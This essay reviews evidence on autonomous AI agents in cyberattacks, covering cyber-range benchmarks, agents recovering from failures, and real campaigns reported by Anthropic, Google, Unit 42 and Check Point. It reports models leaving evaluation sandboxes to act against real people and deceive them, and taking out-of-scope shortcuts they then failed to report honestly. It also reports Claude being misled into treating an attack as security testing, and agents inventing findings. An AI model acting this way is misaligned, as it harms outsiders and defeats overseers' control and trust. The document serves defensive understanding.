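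Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, succeeding on 69.3% of the servers that had one harmless service and 68.7% of those that had three. The weakest model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, succeeded on 12.0% and 10.7%. These figures count a server as a success if any of three attempts worked, so the top model's success rate for a single attempt could be as low as about 23%. Success rates correlated strongly with the models' scores on a general benchmark (0.89 and 0.83 for the two kinds of server). The newest model tested was from December 2025, so the stronger models of 2026 would probably do better.

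Adding more harmless services reduced the average success rate across all the models surprisingly little, from about 39% with one harmless service to 36% with three. Choosing between four services is evidently not the main difficulty, but an attacker on a company network has far more services to choose from.

Luo and colleagues attribute 46% of the failures to the limits of the tools, such as a library with no attack for the flaw, and 42% to the agent using its tools badly. They conclude that tools limit the strongest models more than reasoning does. This probably understates the role of planning, because their category of bad tool use includes agents that chose the wrong attack and then kept changing its settings instead of trying another. Deng and colleagues, who also studied failed runs, would have called that premature commitment.

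An agent's quick first survey could miss the vulnerable service. When the survey found nothing at all, the agent often ran a more thorough one and found the service. But when the survey found one harmless service, the agent could take the survey as complete and spend its remaining steps attacking the harmless service.

### Counting completions and counting recoveries

Luo and colleagues describe one successful run in which Alibaba's Qwen3-235B recovered from several failures. The agent repeatedly attacked a harmless service, concluded that it was probably not the weak point, and moved to another service. Its first attack there failed, so it chose a second, which did not run because of a conflict in the agent's own settings. The agent corrected the setting and got in.

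This run includes a change of route, a substitution and a corrected retry, so it shows that agents can recover from failed steps. It doesn't show how often they recover, because the researchers chose it to illustrate what agents can do and don't report how many actions failed across the 300 servers or how many of those failures the agents overcame.

AISI's range scores have the same gap, because they record how far each attempt gets and recovery has to be inferred from that. A completed attempt might include dozens of recoveries, or little might have gone wrong. AISI acknowledges that its progress curves can't show whether an agent stopped because it lacked the skill for a particular step or because it couldn't sustain a plan for long enough.

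Giving the agent part of the answer is one way to separate these explanations. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of realistic ranges from academic researchers, does this for attacks on web applications. Most agents improved substantially when told which addresses were vulnerable, so finding the weak point had been a major obstacle. The researchers identify exploration and planning over several steps as the main bottlenecks. GPT-5.5 carried out complex attacks in one of their ranges but did not take over all of it.

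They also tested PentestGPT v2 on cases where other agents had failed. It could survey the targets and test for weaknesses, but it did not search systematically for login details that would have let it go further, and it could not build its partial successes into a wider attack. Deng and colleagues had described the same failure to connect steps in older systems, and had designed PentestGPT v2 to prevent it.

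Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* maps attacks in advance as trees, which set out the preconditions of each step and the branches that lead from it. An evaluator can use such a tree to see which branch an agent was on when it failed and whether it then moved to one that was still open. *CyScenarioBench* reports that models that do well on separate tasks may still fail to put them in order, follow a branching operation or fix errors that their own actions caused.

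Evaluators did not report a recovery rate for any of these tests. To calculate one, they would have to identify every failed action, classify what the agent did next, and count how often the attack made progress again. They would also have to cause some failures deliberately, so that every agent faced the same ones. The experiments that deceived Caldera's planners came close to this, because the researchers changed the network during the attack and counted the extra failed actions. Nobody has yet published a similar experiment for a frontier model on a long cyber range.

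### When an agent looks outside the range

A completion also counts only if it comes from the attack the test was meant to measure. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked sometimes tried a shortcut that was out of scope or against the rules. Some searched the internet for the solution, and others attacked systems outside the task. Stronger models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones.

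The models did not reliably report the shortcuts when AISI asked about them, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore has people review the records of its published evaluations. To the best of its knowledge, no successful shortcut has inflated a published result. This makes the range scores reasonably trustworthy, though that depends on how well the reviewers can spot shortcuts.

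A more serious case followed within days. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes an evaluation of seven models that made 122 attempts on two ranges. In 10 attempts, an agent went beyond the simulated network and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single attempt.

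Mythos 5 made 43 of the attempts, so it went out of bounds in about one in five. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, which tried to deceive people into helping it. A person who reviewed its work refused to approve it. The attempts that could have caused serious harm failed, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it considers the margin narrow in several cases.

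AISI attributes this behavior to the agents trying to complete the task. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone. When the routes inside the range failed, the agents kept looking and found some outside it. In some attempts, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also went out of bounds when they had the instructions they needed.

This behaviour is closely related to the persistence that earns a high score on a cyber range. An agent that responds to each failure by looking for another way will finish more long attacks than one that stops. That search does not rule out routes that are possible but not allowed. The agent is like an office employee who cannot find a key in the building and tricks a stranger outside into making one.

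Planners such as Bounty Hunter had less opportunity to do this because people supplied the actions they could choose from. A language-model agent's limits have to come from its training, its instructions and the network around it. In this evaluation, AISI had allowed open internet access, switched off the developers' misuse filters, and given no specific instruction to leave outsiders alone.

AISI warns against reading too much into a small number of events in unusual conditions. It could not establish when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, or how far they believed everything was part of the test. Anthropic has described four other incidents in which that confusion had an obvious source, because an evaluation partner had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access but had connected it by mistake.

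Anthropic cited incidents like these when it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" in its report on Mythos 5.1. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra took similar unsanctioned actions in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. AISI is now restricting internet access in its ranges, building monitors that can block an action during an attempt, and checking beforehand that the intended route works.

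## Autonomous agents in real attacks

The agents in AISI's incident acted against real organisations although nobody had told them to. In another incident that summer, an OpenAI agent hacked the AI development platform Hugging Face, apparently without aiming at particular targets, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). Criminals and spies also deliberately use agents to attack victims, and several companies have published accounts of such attacks.

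In these cases, agents attacked networks that nobody had prepared for them, whereas AISI's ranges had no defenders and the Bounty Hunter tests needed antivirus software switched off. But because the attacks were not experiments, investigators have to reconstruct each one from the records it left, which seldom include every failed step.

### Espionage with human approval

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

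People chose the targets and misled Claude into treating the work as defensive security testing. Claude then surveyed the networks, looked for weaknesses and prepared attacks, often on several targets at once. A surrounding program kept track of each attack, moved it from one phase to the next and combined results from different sessions, so the model did not do all the planning. Claude also recorded its findings in files, so a campaign could resume after a break or pass to another operator.

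The operators stepped in mainly to approve the move from surveying a network to breaking in, approve the use of stolen credentials to reach further systems, and decide which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting data, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

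Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. This estimate measures effort, so a four-hour survey counts far more than a ten-minute decision to attack. People had a larger share of the control than of the work, because an operator could have stopped the attack by withholding approval.

The main failure Anthropic describes is that Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It claimed to have credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Claude did test the credentials it collected, and a false password fails as soon as someone tries it, but mistaking a public document for a secret produces no error, so somebody has to recognise that the document is public.

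According to Anthropic, the attackers had to check every claimed result carefully, which remains an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The approval points probably helped the attackers catch errors in these results as well as keep control. Anthropic doesn't report how many steps failed or what Claude usually did next, so the case is better evidence of how people and agents divided the work than of how well the agents recovered.

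### An attack system without approval points

A year later, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported on attackers who had moved from prompting a model to running groups of agents. The main example is a system that Google's researchers call exploit_agent. Otto explains that it watches for security fixes to widely used web software, infers the flaw each one repairs, then writes and launches an attack. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) reports that it launches without waiting for a person's approval.

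A person still had to install the system and give it a purpose. Data on the server where Google found it pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. To pursue that purpose, the system chose which flaw to attack and how.

The order of the system's stages looks fixed, though, much like a playbook. The system compares two versions of a program, writes an attack and tries it, and language models do the difficult work within each stage. Google also found scripts for use after a break-in, such as for surveying the network from inside and guessing passwords, but their presence does not show that an agent decided when to use them. The system therefore seems to have had more independence than Claude had in the espionage campaign, but a narrower set of decisions to make.

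The published details describe exploit_agent's design more fully than its behavior when an attack failed. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age that agents now explore several attack paths and troubleshoot errors by themselves, but she appears to have been describing attackers' agents in general. Google had made a similar observation earlier in the year. CyberInsider reports that in one of the cases behind that observation, a financially motivated attacker used several agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in under six hours.

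After the developers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attacks on those flaws appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. Such failures may matter less to someone who wants access to any vulnerable website, because they can try the next site. A spy or a penetration tester with one particular target has to find another way in.

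### Agents that take over after the break-in

The clearest published examples of recovery come from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns in which attackers used agents with standard tools to move across different kinds of system. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports more than ten such campaigns between July and September 2026. The victims included government bodies, manufacturers and hotels.

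In these campaigns, a person set the objective and made the strategic choices, such as telling the agent to target the payment system. The person also supplied the first foothold, a hidden program on a web server for controlling the server remotely. The agent surveyed the network, collected credentials, sought higher privileges, moved to other machines and reported back. This resembles Caldera, whose planners also start from a computer the attacker already controls.

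In one campaign, the agent failed to gain higher privileges and then tried five different techniques in turn. When ready-made attack programs did not run, it built its own versions on the target. In another campaign, the target blocked one way of requesting credentials, and the agent succeeded with a newer one.

These responses are examples of two kinds of recovery described at the start of the report. Building a new version of a program is a corrected retry, and moving to a different technique is a substitution. The five techniques would count as different approaches even under the strict test used by Lovelace and colleagues, but Faisal does not say whether any of them worked. The examples also come from attacks that investigators selected as notable, so they show that agents can recover but not how often they do.

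The agents worked quickly. The median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds when a person was in control and 1.4 seconds once an agent took over. In one attack, an agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity spread over two days, an average of one every 10.5 seconds. If its usual gap was close to the 1.4-second median, it worked in bursts with longer pauses between them. Another campaign lasted 12 days and involved more than 8,000 commands.

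### Inside the attackers' consoles

Check Point, another security company, studied attacks from the operators' side. *Inside ARTEX* (2026) describes ARTEX, an open-source platform that connects language models to a group of agents that plan tests, run tools and record their findings. Its developer meant it for authorised penetration tests. After attackers used it against South Korean banks, the developer withdrew the public source code, but other people kept copies available.

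Check Point found 2,557 systems that were running ARTEX or had run it, 1,608 of them live and open to the internet. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) gives a later count of 8,427 exposed consoles, most of which first appeared after ARTEX was taken down. These figures show how widely the software spread but not how many attacks took place, because researchers counted internet addresses and some consoles may belong to people running authorised tests.

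The most useful evidence comes from ten consoles that exposed their whole databases, including the operators' instructions and the agents' steps. Gibson (2026), in *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks*, summarises what Check Point found in them. Operators typically set a goal, left the agents to work, and returned mainly to check progress, ask whether the agents had broken into a target, or change priorities.

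In one campaign aimed at stealing cryptocurrency, the operator set 292 objectives and gave no further instructions. The agents exchanged 400,791 messages, about 1,370 per objective, and recorded 230 findings. Across the ten consoles, agents got into exposed databases, obtained cloud credentials and ran their own code on victims' machines. One agent planned and carried out an attack through a supplier on its own.

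The cryptocurrency campaign nevertheless earned its operator nothing. One reason was that agents sometimes took a successful reply from a payment or trading service as proof that they had stolen the money, when it only confirmed that the service had received their request. No operator checked these claims, so the agents went uncorrected. Peng and colleagues saw the same fault in tests where agents reported false flags.

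The operators stepped in when a model's safeguards interfered with the attack. Check Point saw this happen only with Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The operator, rather than the agents, decided to switch to less restricted models, and the agents then continued.

### Which attack was the first?

At least four attacks have a claim to be the first of their kind, and two of them came between the Anthropic and Google reports. In July 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig described a ransomware operation in which an agent scouted the target, stole credentials, moved through the network and destroyed data. The News International's *Researchers uncover first fully autonomous AI ransomware attack* (2026) reports Sysdig's view that no person directly steered it. In August, TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* described an attack tool that combined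 eight AI models.

| Claim | What was new, by the claim's own definition | What the definition leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | An attack at scale, carried out largely without human intervention | "Largely" allows for people who choose targets and approve steps |
| Sysdig, July 2026 | A ransomware operation run entirely by an AI agent | A person may still have set the goal |
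| TechRadar, August 2026 | An autonomous "end-to-end" attack | Where the two ends are, since the summary speaks of hunting for vulnerabilities |
| Google, November 2026 | Language models that find a flaw, write the attack and break in | Who or what makes the decisions after the break-in |

The claims are mostly compatible under their own definitions, but they conflict when worded more broadly. As Otto puts it, Google's analysts believe they found the first attack that AI ran from start to finish without human involvement. If Sysdig's description is accurate, an agent had already done something very similar by July. Vanderlee's wording to Information Age is more careful and easier to defend, because it refers to the first example "that we identified" and covers only finding the flaw, writing the attack and using it to gain access.

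Reports of the same attack can differ. The News International says the Sysdig agent carried out the operation entirely by itself, while Pal (2026), in *AI agent reportedly carried out an entire ransomware attack on its own*, describes minimal human intervention and adds that the agent adapted to failures. Attacks may also be reported in a different order from the one in which they happened, since an attack may run for months before anyone finds it. No company sees more than a small part of what attackers do, so an attack described as the "first" is only the first that somebody noticed and reported.

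### What investigators see and what they infer

Each company's evidence shows a different part of an attack. Anthropic could read the spies' requests to Claude and Claude's answers, but it could not see their use of other models or the work people did by hand. Its estimate that AI did 80% to 90% of the work is inferred from the number and pace of requests and the pattern of activity.

Google recovered code, scripts and victim data from a server. The code shows what the system could do, and the victim data suggests whom its operator was targeting. The evidence of the operator's identity is weaker, consisting of Russian-language comments in the code that someone else could have written or copied. Google did not name a group or a state.

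Unit 42 studied commands and scripts from the attacks, which can show failed attempts directly. Its researchers still had to infer from the speed and style of the commands whether a person or an agent was in control. Check Point had the fullest view, because the databases held both the instructions and the results. But the ten consoles it studied belonged to operators who had left them open to strangers. Such operators may be less careful than most, which could partly explain why one of them earned nothing from 400,000 messages.

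At the other extreme, researchers at Symantec recovered an agent's instructions without seeing it carry out an attack. They set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and the agent tried to use it as its model. Poireault (2026) reports in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* that the instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval. The decoy did not run the agent's tools, so the instructions are evidence only of what the agent's developers intended. It is not known whether the agent could sustain a long attack or would have stalled after fifty steps, like some agents in the laboratory tests.

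Nearly all of these investigators work for companies that sell protection. On the day it released its report, Google also published *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), a companion post that promotes its AI defence product. Palo Alto Networks lists 15 of its products and services above the text of the Unit 42 report. Anthropic sells the model that the spies used, and its report recommends that security teams try AI for defence.

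This interest gives companies a reason to choose the most dramatic description, but it does not make the findings false. In *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act*, Forrester complained of hype from security vendors about AI attacks but still considered Anthropic's disclosure important. It described the use of AI as bordering on agentic, a more cautious phrase than Anthropic's own. The details that make the threat look smaller deserve particular weight because the companies had little commercial reason to include them. These details include the invented credentials, the cryptocurrency campaign that earned nothing, and Unit 42's finding that people still made the strategic decisions.

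### Faster and cheaper, but not new

In these cases, agents changed the speed and cost of attacks more than the methods. Unit 42's figures show the change in speed. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that AI makes work cheaper for small criminal groups that might once have needed a specialist. Symantec's researchers also thought that combining so many techniques in one self-directed agent lowers the skill an attacker needs, according to Poireault.

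The methods were mostly familiar. The spies in the case Anthropic reported relied overwhelmingly on open-source testing tools, the attackers Unit 42 described used standard ones, and Symantec found no new technique in the instructions it captured. The agents added the ability to choose among known techniques and continue without a person entering commands.

Google's case shows how speed can weaken one of the usual defences, even though familiar methods should be easier to defend against than new ones. Installing security fixes is basic advice, but attackers can also use a fix to find the flaw. Costello points out that a fix is public as soon as it is released but protects an organisation only once it is installed. If a program can turn a fix into an attack within hours, the advice is still correct, but installing fixes once a month is too slow.

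### What failed attempts give defenders

Persistence can make an attacker easier to detect, because every attempt can leave a trace. Otto reports that, according to Google's analysts, these tools trade stealth for speed and leave noisy evidence. An agent that tries five techniques to gain higher privileges gives defenders up to five chances to notice it, instead of the one they would have had if it had chosen correctly the first time.

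If each failed attempt independently has a 5% chance of causing an alert that somebody acts on, five failures would expose the attacker 23% of the time and 20 failures 64% of the time. But if a network doesn't record a certain kind of event, repeating that event a hundred times won't make detection more likely. The benefit to defenders therefore depends on recording many kinds of activity and having a person or program that responds.

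Stopping an agent also depends on responding quickly. In one campaign that Unit 42 reported, an agent reached a second server and planted backdoors in more than 40 places on it in less than half an hour. An alert that a person reads the next morning would help with the clean-up but would not stop an attack that fast. Automatically blocking an account or disconnecting a machine at the first signs of a burst of failed actions could interrupt the agent while it is still looking for another way in or around. However, automatic blocks will sometimes cut off an employee who has done nothing wrong.

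The company that provides the model can also interrupt an attack. The espionage campaign's sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect it. The company banned the accounts as it found them and warned the affected organisations. This works only while the attacker depends on that company's service, and the operators that Check Point studied could change models.

Defenders may also be able to use the agents' mistakes. MITRE's experiments with Caldera showed that false information could slow or stop an automated attacker, and Symantec's decoy captured an agent's full instructions. The agents on Check Point's consoles could not always tell a polite reply from a successful theft, which suggests that a convincing decoy could occupy similar agents for some time. An attacker who checks results as carefully as the spies Anthropic reported had to would be harder to fool, but would lose much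 of the agents' speed.
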